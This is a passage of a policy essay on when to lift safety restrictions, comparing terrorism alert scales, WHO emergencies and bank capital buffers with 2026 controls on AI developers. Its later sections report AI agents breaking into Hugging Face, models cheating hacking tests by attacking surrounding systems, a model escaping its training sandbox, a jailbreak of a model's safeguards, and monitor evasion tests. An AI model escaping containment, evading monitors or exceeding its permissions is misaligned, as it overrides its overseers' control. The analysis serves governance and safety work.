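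Officials raised the national level from yellow to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003 and returned it to yellow within about a month each time, but they never lowered it to blue or green. The level for air travel rose in August 2006 after British police uncovered a plot against airliners, and it was still orange when the scale ended in 2011.

Fear of blame probably explains much of this, and it might also affect an official who has to lift a control on automated AI research. Officials could move back to yellow once a particular threat had passed, but moving to green required them to vouch for the country's general safety.

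In September 2009 a task force of the Homeland Security Advisory Council, which advises the US Department of Homeland Security, reported that the public had lost confidence in the scale. It recommended cutting the five levels to three, with "guarded" as both the lowest level and the normal state.

In April 2011 the department replaced the scale with the National Terrorism Advisory System. It now issues alerts about specific threats, each with an expiry date. Officials have to act to extend an alert, whereas under the old scale they had to act to lower the level.

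But an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a warning will end. In December 2015 the department added bulletins, which describe more general threats and also expire. For about three years it issued a new bulletin each time the last one expired. Renewal can become routine if officials don't have to show what has changed since the last decision, and the same could happen to a restriction on AI research.

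### Ending a global health emergency, and declaring it again

The World Health Organization (WHO) also relies on regular review. Under the International Health Regulations, its Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from a committee of experts, and ends it through a similar procedure. An event qualifies if it is extraordinary, poses a risk of spreading between countries and may need a coordinated response. The regulations set no number of cases for declaring or ending an emergency. But the temporary recommendations that come with a declaration expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, so the question of ending the emergency comes up regularly. Emergencies can still last for years, and the one WHO declared for polio in May 2014 was still in force ten years later.

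WHO has declared an emergency twice over mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash. The first began in July 2022, although most members of WHO's emergency committee were against declaring it. WHO ended it in May 2023, when reported cases over the latest three months were almost 90% lower than in the previous three. Three months later, WHO issued longer-term recommendations to keep countries monitoring the disease, so some measures outlasted the emergency. The second emergency lasted from August 2024 to September 2025.

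The second declaration does not clearly show that the first emergency ended too early. The 2022 outbreak spread mainly in Europe and the Americas, and cases there stayed far below their peak. The 2024 emergency was largely a response to a different strain, which had spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to neighbouring countries. But the Congo had already reported record numbers of suspected cases in 2023, the year the first emergency ended. The worldwide total had fallen because the largest outbreaks had faded, even though the disease was getting worse in one country. A regulator that lifted a control when the average speed-up across AI developers fell could similarly miss one developer whose research was still accelerating.

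## What do the release rules for bank capital buffers show?

WHO has no numerical threshold for declaring or ending an emergency. Bank regulators have a numerical guide for a safeguard called the countercyclical capital buffer, but they use it mainly to decide when to build the buffer up. They rely on other evidence and their own judgement to decide when to release it.

Capital is the money that a bank's shareholders have put into the business or left in it, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set a minimum as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments added up so that riskier ones count for more. The countercyclical buffer is extra capital that banks build up above that minimum in a credit boom and may use in a downturn. When the buffer is 1.25%, a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs another £1.25 billion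 of capital.

Bank regulators release this buffer when danger arrives, so that banks can use it, whereas an AI regulator would lift a restriction on automated AI research when danger recedes. An AI regulator who copied the bank rule would remove the controls just as an accident began, so only parts of the scheme can apply to AI research.

### The formula for building up

The formula comes from the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010). The committee, whose members are central banks and bank supervisors, sets international standards. Its measure of danger is the credit-to-GDP gap. To calculate it, a regulator divides the total borrowing of households and companies by the country's GDP and subtracts the long-run trend of that ratio. The trend uses only past data and gives more weight to recent quarters. If the gap is between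 2 and 10 percentage points,

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

Below 2 the buffer is zero, and above 10 it stays at 2.5%. A gap of 6 gives 1.25%.

The committee chose the lower number so that banks would start building extra capital two to three years before a crisis but need none in normal times. It chose the upper number so that the buffer would have been full before the worst past crises. Its figures for Britain, from before the buffer existed, show how the formula would have worked.

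| Quarter | UK gap (points) | Buffer under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 2004 Q3 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006 Q1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2006 Q3 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2006 Q4 | 9.0 | 2.19% |
| 2007 Q1 | 10.3 | 2.5% |
| 2007 Q3 (crisis begins) | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 23.8 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q2 | 21.0 | 2.5% |

The 2 and the 10 set the size of the buffer and are not release and trigger thresholds. At a gap of 6 the formula gives 1.25% whether the gap is rising or falling, so it has no hysteresis. It limits flapping by responding gradually. In late 2006 the gap went from 10.0 to 9.0 and back to 10.3. A control with a single threshold of 10 would have come on, gone off and come on again in three consecutive quarters, while the buffer would have dipped from 2.5% to 2.19% and recovered. A complete halt can't be graded in this way, but an AI regulator could tighten a computing cap in proportion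 to the measured speed-up, so that a noisy reading would change the cap only slightly.

Regulators announce increases up to 12 months ahead to give banks time to raise the money, but cuts take effect at once. In the British example, the formula first reached 2.5% in the third quarter of 2006. With a full year's notice, banks would have had to hold that much from the third quarter of 2007, when the crisis began.

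### Why the gap is a poor guide to release

The formula would still have called for the full 2.5% in mid-2009, nearly two years into the crisis. The gap widened in early 2009 because credit grew by 3% in a quarter when GDP fell by 1%. British credit would have had to be about 6% smaller for the formula to drop below 2.5% in the following quarter. The buffer exists to prevent such cuts in lending, so a release tied to the gap would have come only after they had happened.

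Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, found the same pattern across more than 40 banking crises in 36 countries. They first tested which indicators warned of a crisis within the next three years. The credit-to-GDP gap performed best. With a threshold of 10 points, it signalled 67% of the crises and gave a false alarm in 11% of the other quarters.

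They then tested which indicators marked the start of a crisis, within a window of three quarters. A fall in the gap caught at most 14% of crises in the full sample, whichever threshold they tried. The best economic indicator, a drop in credit growth below 8%, caught 43% with few false alarms. Corporate credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments, caught three of the four crises with available data. But a spread above 2 percentage points was about as likely to appear outside a crisis as in one. Spreads in Canada and Australia both passed that level in 2007, but neither country had a banking crisis.

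Credit is slow to fall in a crisis because companies draw on loans that banks have already promised them and banks hesitate to demand repayment of old ones. The Basel Committee also found faults in other indicators. In several countries, including Germany and the United States, GDP kept growing for more than a year after the crisis began. Property and share prices tend to fall well before a crisis, and banks could manipulate surveys of credit conditions. The committee therefore left the release to regulators' judgement. They can reduce the buffer as banks' losses appear in published results, but may need to act sooner if market indicators show severe stress.

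Drehmann and colleagues concluded that policymakers may need much more discretion in releasing buffers than in building them up. The finding that the measure that gives the best warning can be nearly useless for deciding when to release is probably more useful for AI controls than any particular indicator. It means a regulator has to test a release variable separately.

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), of the US central bank, questioned the gap even as a guide to building up buffers. In *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, they recalculated the American gap with data that arrived later and found that the trend changed substantially. A policymaker might therefore overestimate a boom or miss one. Drehmann and colleagues replied that the useful test is whether the gap warns of crises, and in their full sample its warnings were no better when they calculated it with future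 data. This answers the objection for banking, where there are dozens of crises to test against, but nobody could run the same test on a trend in AI capability.

### The releases of March 2020

The pandemic was the first large test of releasing the buffers. On 11 March 2020 the Bank of England cut the UK buffer from 1% to zero. Within a week Sweden had cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero, Norway from 2.5% to 1% and Hong Kong from 2% to 1%. Germany cancelled a buffer of 0.25% that was due to start in July.

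The Bank of England also said it expected to keep the rate at zero for at least 12 months. With a year's notice before any increase, British banks could expect about two years without a higher requirement. The Basel Committee had recommended announcements like this in 2010. A bank that expects to replace the capital soon has a strong reason to hoard it, which defeats the purpose of the release. The UK buffer returned to 1% in December 2022 and reached 2% in July 2023.

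Promising not to reimpose a control for a minimum period makes releasing capital buffers work for banks, but the same promise would be risky for controls on automated AI research.

It is hard to tell how much the cuts increased lending. The Bank of England estimated that its cut could support up to £190 billion of loans to businesses, but that was the amount the freed capital allowed, calculated before banks had lent any of it. Company borrowing rose in many countries that spring, but governments were also guaranteeing loans, central banks were offering banks cheap funds, and companies short of cash were drawing on existing credit lines, so the rise alone is weak evidence that the cuts increased lending.

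An explicit release should have some effect on lending because it lowers the regulatory threshold. Banks may be reluctant to let their capital fall below that threshold in a crisis, even when the rules allow it, because of how investors and supervisors might react. But the earlier research that Drehmann and colleagues reviewed found that capital requirements restrain lending mainly at banks that are short of capital and cash, so a release would have little effect on lending by a bank that already had plenty of both.

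The 2010 guidance puts no automatic restriction on released capital, but it lets supervisors stop a bank from paying it out to shareholders if that would be imprudent. British and euro-area supervisors asked banks in March 2020 to suspend dividends. An AI regulator could attach a similar condition when it lifts a cap, for example by requiring a developer to use part of the restored computing power for safety research.

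### A buffer for normal times

A regulator can release a buffer only if banks have built one, and many countries entered the pandemic with their buffers at zero because credit had not boomed. Several authorities have since decided to require a buffer in ordinary conditions, which they call a positive neutral rate. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) counts at least 17 jurisdictions that have adopted or are adopting this approach. Their target rates range from 0.5% in Greece to 2% in the United Kingdom, Sweden, the Netherlands and Poland. The committee does not require the policy and takes no position on whether it is better than the alternatives.

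One reason for the change is that some shocks have nothing to do with credit. The Bank of England had released its buffer after the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union and again in the pandemic, and it could not have built up capital in anticipation of either. Another reason is that regulators may recognise a boom too late or underestimate it. The Bank of England's analysis suggests that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5–5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely cutting their lending, whereas the 2010 formula stops at 2.5%.

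Regulators choose the neutral rate in different ways. Some run stress tests, which estimate how much capital banks would lose in an imagined recession. The Dutch central bank based its 2% rate mainly on the largest losses Dutch banks had accumulated in earlier crises, which came to €12 billion between 2007 and 2016. It also wanted a buffer large enough to release in part, so that it could release more if a crisis got worse.

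A neutral buffer does not necessarily raise the requirement in a boom. In some countries it adds to the old maximum, while in others banks only start building the buffer earlier. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the ESRB, an EU body that monitors risks to the financial system, report that the authorities using this approach in 17 European countries do not expect higher requirements at the peak of the cycle (ECB and ESRB, 2025).

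The change sometimes required new law. Hong Kong amended its legislation in 2023 because excessive credit growth had been a precondition for any buffer above zero. A law on automated research that tied controls to a single indicator could similarly prevent a regulator from acting on a danger that the indicator missed.

Some AI safeguards also take too long to create in an emergency. A regulator could not recruit auditors, agree on access to developers' computing records and learn to interpret them within a week. This is a reason to keep such safeguards in place in calm periods and apply release rules only to stricter controls, such as caps and halts.

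### What an AI regulator could use

| | Bank buffer | Restriction on automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators tighten it when | Danger is building up | Danger is building up |
| Regulators release it when | Losses or market stress arrive | Danger recedes |
| The more urgent change | Release | Imposition |
| The change that can wait for notice | Increase | Lifting |

In both cases, the less urgent change should come with advance notice. An AI regulator should therefore be able to impose a cap at once but announce its end some weeks in advance. Auditors could use that time to check the evidence, and other developers or governments could object. The drawback is that the cap would end later. Advance notice of a cap, by contrast, would give developers a reason to hurry before it took effect, as traders may have before a market halt.

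Under the 2010 guidance, authorities can also reduce the buffer gradually if credit growth slows and risks recede without a crisis. This kind of release resembles the AI case more closely. The slow fall of the credit-to-GDP gap does much less harm then, since nobody needs the capital urgently. A lagging indicator might therefore be acceptable for lifting a restriction on research, although it would be a bad choice for imposing one.

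What regulators call "guided discretion" also carries over. According to the ECB, policymakers use buffer guides based on risk indicators and apply discretion based on other data and qualitative assessments. National authorities must calculate and publish the result of the standard formula, but they may set a different rate if they explain why. The Basel Committee suggests that authorities review the decision at least every quarter.

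Guided discretion differs from a latch because the published number puts pressure on the official who decides. Drehmann and colleagues note that political obstacles make it hard to build buffers in a boom, which is an argument for rules. An official who ignores the guide at least has to defend the decision in public. With AI controls, the pressure could also favor lifting restrictions. American officials never lowered the terrorism alert below yellow, and nothing obliged them to explain why. If a published guide indicated that a cap should end, a regulator who kept it would have to give reasons.

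The bank rules also reduce what borrowers gain by turning to a foreign bank when their country raises its buffer. Foreign regulators must require their own banks to hold the same buffer, up to 2.5%, against loans they make in that country. For example, a bank with 60% of its lending in a country with a 2% buffer and 40% in a country with a 1% buffer needs a buffer of 1.6%. The rule depends on every regulator knowing where each loan was made, and no comparable record exists of where AI research takes place.

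### Mehta's index for surges in AI capability

In July 2026, Pranav Mehta of MATS Research in Berkeley published *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which applies these bank rules to AI. The paper covers AI systems that developers use internally for research, testing and production, so its scheme would cover automated AI research. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot, because the US agencies Mehta has in mind have no power to require the reports it needs.

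Each model gets three scores. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by a factor for the model's autonomy and another for its reach, each between 0 and 1. The second counts hours of expert testing, giving more weight to testers who are independent and have full access to the model. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations. Worse scores bring stricter controls, just as a bank must hold more capital against riskier assets.

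Mehta works through an invented model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. The best estimates are 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which give a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do, the regulator uses the upper estimates, 0.85 and 0.25, which give 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so incomplete disclosure puts the model in that tier. Testers have logged 1,680 hours, which count as 588 after weighting, below the minimum of 1,000. The safety score is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75.

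These figures imply a kind of release rule, although Mehta does not present them as one. If full disclosure confirmed the best estimates, the model would fall below the strictest tier without any change to the model. The missing 412 weighted hours would take a national safety institute about 1,030 hours with the limited access in the example, or 412 with full access. The safety score would rise only if the model behaved better. Mehta requires an independent evaluation before anyone reconsiders the tier, which slows switching, but does not set a lower boundary for leaving a tier than for entering it. All the boundaries are illustrative.

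The Capability Surge Index corresponds to the countercyclical buffer. It tracks how fast the combined Compute-at-Risk of the leading developers' models has grown over a period of weeks to a few quarters. Results from dangerous-capability tests and the rate of improvement on AI agent benchmarks supplement it as faster signals. Controls tighten when capability surges and relax in calmer periods. A public coordinator would have to respond to the index openly but would keep the final decision, as in guided discretion. A model that crossed a threshold on a dangerous-capability test could face tighter controls at once, even if the index had not yet risen.

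Mehta argues that rules which visibly relax during plateaus are more likely to survive changes of government than rules that only tighten. But neither the main text nor the appendices give the index values at which controls would tighten or relax, whereas Basel's formula has specific numbers (2, 10 and 2.5%).

Even with its numbers chosen, the index would not reflect increases in the leading system's autonomy, which matter most for automated research. Mehta scales autonomy relative to the most autonomous system seen so far, so the leading system always scores 1. If the next generation could do research with half as much supervision, its factor would still be 1, and the older models' factors would fall. The combined score would reflect more computing power and wider use, but benchmarks and capability tests would have to measure the gain in autonomy.

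An index of growth can also fall while the danger stays high. Suppose the combined score goes from 100 to 200 to 400 in successive quarters and then stays at 400. Growth drops from 100% a quarter to zero, so controls tied to growth would relax even though the score was four times its starting level. This kind of adjustment can be justified for banks, because economies tend to carry more credit as they develop, and a high ratio of credit to GDP can become normal. As with a threshold that resets every quarter, that justification does not extend to AI research.

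Mehta acknowledges several limits to the analogy. Accountants can check a bank's balance sheet, but no similar check exists for AI capability. Investors constantly reprice a bank's risk, while no market does this for an AI developer. Credit cycles last for years, whereas AI can change within weeks, which leaves supervisors little time to judge. If buffers fail, a central bank can still lend to the banks, but nobody could do the equivalent once a dangerous AI system had spread. Mehta does not list the difference in direction between releasing a buffer and lifting a restriction.

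Developers would also have reason to manipulate their scores. Banks lowered their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models, so the Basel Committee no longer lets a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets be less than 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta proposes that developers publish both their own score and a standard one, so that outsiders can see any difference.

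Mehta raises a more serious objection, that ratios and tiers built on uncertain estimates could give false assurance. In response, the paper proposes treating the scores as measurements that still need calibration and testing the scheme in exercises, such as a simulated surge at several developers at once. Nobody has run those exercises yet.

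## How have restrictions on AI developers been lifted so far?

In the best-documented cases from 2026, officials and companies lifted restrictions on AI developers after adding safeguards, or set them to end on a date. No restriction in these cases was lifted because a measured danger had fallen to a set level. Lawmakers have written numerical rules for lifting restrictions, but the clearest ones apply to online platforms and listed companies.

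### Exit rules in law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", the risk of serious, large-scale harm. Providers must look for and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

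Article 52 of the EU AI Act lets the provider of a designated model ask the Commission to reassess it, but no sooner than six months after the designation. The request must give detailed and objective reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must consider the request, though it can decide not to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. The designation stays in place until the Commission lifts it, and the Act sets no level at which the Commission has to do so.

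A provider whose model exceeds the computing threshold can argue at the outset that the model is an exception. After that, the provider cannot bring the model back under the threshold, because it cannot undo the computation already used in training. The Commission can raise the threshold as technology improves, but that would lift the restrictions on a model that is just as capable as before.

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission designates a platform as "very large" when it averages at least 45 million users a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The platform must then assess and reduce the risks it creates and pay for a yearly independent audit. The Commission has to end the designation once the platform has stayed below 45 million for an uninterrupted year. Because the threshold is the same in both directions, only the one-year requirement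 keeps a platform with about 45 million users from repeatedly gaining and losing the designation.

Platforms publish their user numbers at least every six months, and each number is an average over the previous six months. A year below the threshold may therefore be based on only two or three published numbers. In May 2025 the Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornography site, because its numbers had stayed below the threshold for a year. The extra duties stop four months after such a decision, just as they start four months after a designation.

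American securities rules set separate thresholds for imposing and lifting a stricter reporting deadline. A listed company becomes a "large accelerated filer" when its public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, reaches $700 million. It must then publish its annual report within 60 days of the end of its financial year. It leaves the category only when its float is below $560 million. The float is tested once a year, at the end of the company's second quarter.

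The SEC adopted the band in 2005 so that companies near the line would not switch category from year to year. In 2020 it raised the lower level from $500 million to $560 million, narrowing the band from $200 million to $140 million. Suppose a company's float has just reached $700 million and typically rises or falls by about 30% in a year. With a single threshold, the company would have an even chance of leaving the category at the next test. A release level of $560 million cuts that chance to 23%, and a release level of $500 million would cut it to 13%. The SEC's 2025 agenda included simplifying these categories, so these figures may change.

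| Rule | Restriction begins | Restriction ends | What limits switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, designated model | Commission decision | Commission decision, on a request made after at least six months | A latch and a minimum wait |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users | A full year below 45 million | A persistence requirement |
| US large accelerated filer | $700 million float | Float below $560 million | A band |

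Under both numerical rules, the restriction has little effect on the number that triggers it. Auditing a platform does not drive away many of its users, and an earlier filing deadline does not lower a company's share price. But a computing cap on automated AI research lowers the index that triggered it, so a full year below the trigger might mean only that the cap was working.

### An export ban that lasted eighteen days

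The US government restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, in June 2026 and lifted the restriction within three weeks. Mythos 5 is Anthropic's most powerful model for cybersecurity, and Fable 5 offers similar abilities to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

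Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and a government review of their report led to the order. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including some from its competitors, could find the same flaws.

The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards.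 In CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick describes two weeks of work with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Engadget reports that he explained the decision in a letter to Anthropic, citing its agreement to look for security risks and deal with them.

Both models were as capable on 30 June as they had been on 12 June, so this release depended entirely on safeguards and a promise. The 99% figure for one technique is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the fault that triggered the order, but weak evidence about other faults. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same, the order did little to reduce the danger while it was in force. The staged return is probably the easiest part for a regulator to copy, and giving 100 organisations access first could have revealed a problem before the public release.

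Anthropic has since proposed a much narrower power for the government. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes a bill the company circulated in October. A federal judge in Washington could suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request if the model posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other official could suspend a model.

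A judge who ordered a suspension would presumably also decide when to end it. Whether a threat is "imminent" is a poor test for that decision, because the suspension itself might be the only reason the threat was no longer imminent. An index has the same feedback problem.

### OpenAI stops and restarts its training

OpenAI's restrictions on itself came closer to a control on automated AI research, because they stopped some of the work of building new models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

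For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stops some uses of its most advanced models after the Hugging Face incident |
| 7 August | OpenAI concludes that its Astra model may have critical hacking abilities, and extends its monitoring |
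| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause, with its largest run still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the largest run |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity |
| 20 September | A model gets out of its closed training environment, and OpenAI pauses frontier training |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes frontier training, still without live internet access |

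OpenAI lifted the August restriction while the measured danger was rising. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart to 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. Four days later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. The release depended on safeguards, as the company's framework allows.

Some of the evidence for those safeguards came from a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and it tested Astra, while the run on hold was for future versions of Astra. Further training can change how a model behaves, so Astra's good result is only partial evidence about the next version.

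OpenAI restarted its workloads in a deliberate order, moving safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. This gave it finer control than stopping or restarting everything at once, because it could have stopped a restarted workload that caused trouble and left the others running.

OpenAI also adopted a rule for individual alarms. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A regulator could similarly keep a restriction in place unless someone had shown that lifting it was safe.

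The second pause followed an incident in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's own statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, dates the incident to 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* incorrectly gives 2 September, which would be only five days after the restart.

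OpenAI paused frontier training, had teams of its own AI agents attack its research environments, and fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident.

On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. If a release is to depend on repairs, somebody independent should check them first, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with Anthropic's safeguards in June.

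### Was this flapping?

OpenAI's two pauses and two restarts in under three months fit the definition of flapping poorly. The second pause followed a new incident, which gave the company information it had lacked in August. By the October restart, OpenAI had also strengthened the closed environments in which it trains its models, so the earlier conditions did not return. It had already cut off live internet access before the September escape and kept it off when training resumed.

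The August restart may instead have been a false release. A model got out of one of OpenAI's environments 23 days after the company decided that they met a higher standard. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had cut the number of connections through which a model might reach the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's agents later found weaknesses in almost all of the services involved. But OpenAI has described the model that got out only as an internal research model, so it may have had nothing to do with the run that restarted on 28 August.

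A wider gap between the thresholds for imposing and lifting controls would not have prevented the second pause, because no index had crossed a threshold. A persistence requirement would also have been hard to apply. No model can escape during a complete pause, so any required number of days without an escape would pass automatically.

Quiet days after a restart carry some information, but not much. Suppose incidents come at random, once every ten weeks on average, which is roughly the gap between the two in 2026. The chance of eleven days without one is then

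e^(−11/70) ≈ 85%

even if nothing has improved. It would take about 30 quiet weeks to bring that chance down to 5%.

Deliberately attacking the environments produces evidence much faster, and OpenAI could do it while the pause was in force. ETV Bharat quotes OpenAI as saying its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI has set aside computing power to continue these attacks and made them part of its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to decide whether training can proceed. But it has not published a pass mark, and the attackers were its own models. A failure to find a way out is convincing only if the attackers are at least as good at finding one as the models in training.

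The ban on live internet access during frontier model training has no clear threshold for lifting it either. OpenAI plans to keep the ban until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those safeguards would look like. The ban therefore stays in place until OpenAI chooses to lift it.

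An earlier episode at OpenAI suggests how this kind of control may loosen. The company paused internal use of a model, then let limited use resume under new controls. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI made those controls deliberately strict at first and later adjusted them to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after use resumed.

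Starting with strict controls and loosening them with experience is sensible, but it lifts them through many small changes that outsiders may never hear about. If a regulator let a developer replace a halt with a lesser control, the regulator would also need to know about changes to that control.

### Anthropic's delays

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) and gave a condition for lifting them. The safeguards were meant to make the model harder to steal and harder to use for building chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was capable enough to require them, but had not established that it was. Anthropic said in its announcement that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that the model had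 not reached the threshold.

This condition would correct a trigger that had fired by mistake. It doesn't cover a model that was dangerous but has since become safe to use, for example because defences against biological weapons have improved.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's models also took unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems. The company halted some tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks before resuming.

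Anthropic later delayed pretraining its next frontier model, but not in response to an incident. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. The company moved the start from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will postpone pretraining again if its work on safety and security has fallen short by then.

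Combining a date with a condition has an advantage over using either alone. Anthropic must make a decision in January because of the date, and the condition means that it can't lift the restriction just because time has passed. But Anthropic has not published a standard for satisfactory progress, and it will judge its own progress.

So far, Anthropic has mostly reported how much effort it has made. Dozens of technical staff have moved to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that number does not show how many remain. It would be better evidence if staff found new issues at a falling rate while searching just as hard.

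Anthropic has restricted its finished models as well. It put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the releases are to stay on hold until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse. Lifting this pause therefore also depends on safeguards, again with no published level that they must reach.

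### How much does a waiting period slow the loop?

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a control on automated AI research in the strict sense. It begins when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, and nobody may use that model to make future models more capable until the wait ends. Safety research is exempt, which lets staff learn about the new model during the wait, but someone has to decide what counts as safety research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could improve both safety and capability.

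Anthropic adopted the wait when AI was already speeding up its research. According to The Straits Times, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That is close to the sustained twofold speed-up that Anthropic has used as a threshold.

How much a waiting period slows automated research depends on how much each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build its next model, and each new model doubles the speed of research once the developer may use it. Without a waiting period, the second model takes 90 days and the third takes 45. With one, the developer must keep using its older models until the wait ends. These invented numbers ignore limits such as the supply of computing power, which would slow the process. The table shows the day on which the developer finishes each model.

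| Waiting period | First model | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 270 | 315 | 338 | 349 |
| 14 days | 180 | 277 | 329 | 359 | 377 |
| 60 days | 180 | 300 | 375 | 420 | 450 |
| 90 days | 180 | 315 | 405 | 450 | 495 |

With a 60-day wait, for example, the developer works at the old speed from day 180 to day 240 and completes a third of the second model. The rest would take 120 days at the old speed but takes 60 at double speed, so the second model is ready on day 300.

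The 14-day wait delays the fifth model by four weeks, and the 90-day wait delays it by almost five months. Without a wait, an unlimited number of models would arrive before day 360, which is impossible in reality but shows how quickly such a loop could get out of control.

But new models can still arrive less than 90 days apart under a 90-day wait. The developer finishes the fourth and fifth models within 45 days of each other, because the second model has completed its wait by then and can help build both. If each generation keeps doubling the speed, the gaps keep shrinking. A waiting period on the use of each model therefore delays the acceleration without capping its speed. To set a minimum gap between models, a law would have to limit how often a developer may train one.

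According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei's proposed law would also let a qualified agency extend the wait of 60 to 90 days, so a model with worrying test results could stay out of research for longer. But the default would still be release. If the agency had too few staff to study a model within 90 days, or did nothing, the model would go to work on its successor. US terrorism bulletins also expire by default, and officials got into the habit of renewing them. An agency might instead get into the habit of letting the wait end, because the company would lose money every day it continued.

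If the agency had to approve the end of the wait, the restriction would stay in place by default, and a cautious official might never approve anything. A compromise would be to let the wait lapse only if the developer has given the agency the access and test results it asked for. The developer could then prolong the restriction by delaying, but the agency could not.

### Too weak or too strong?

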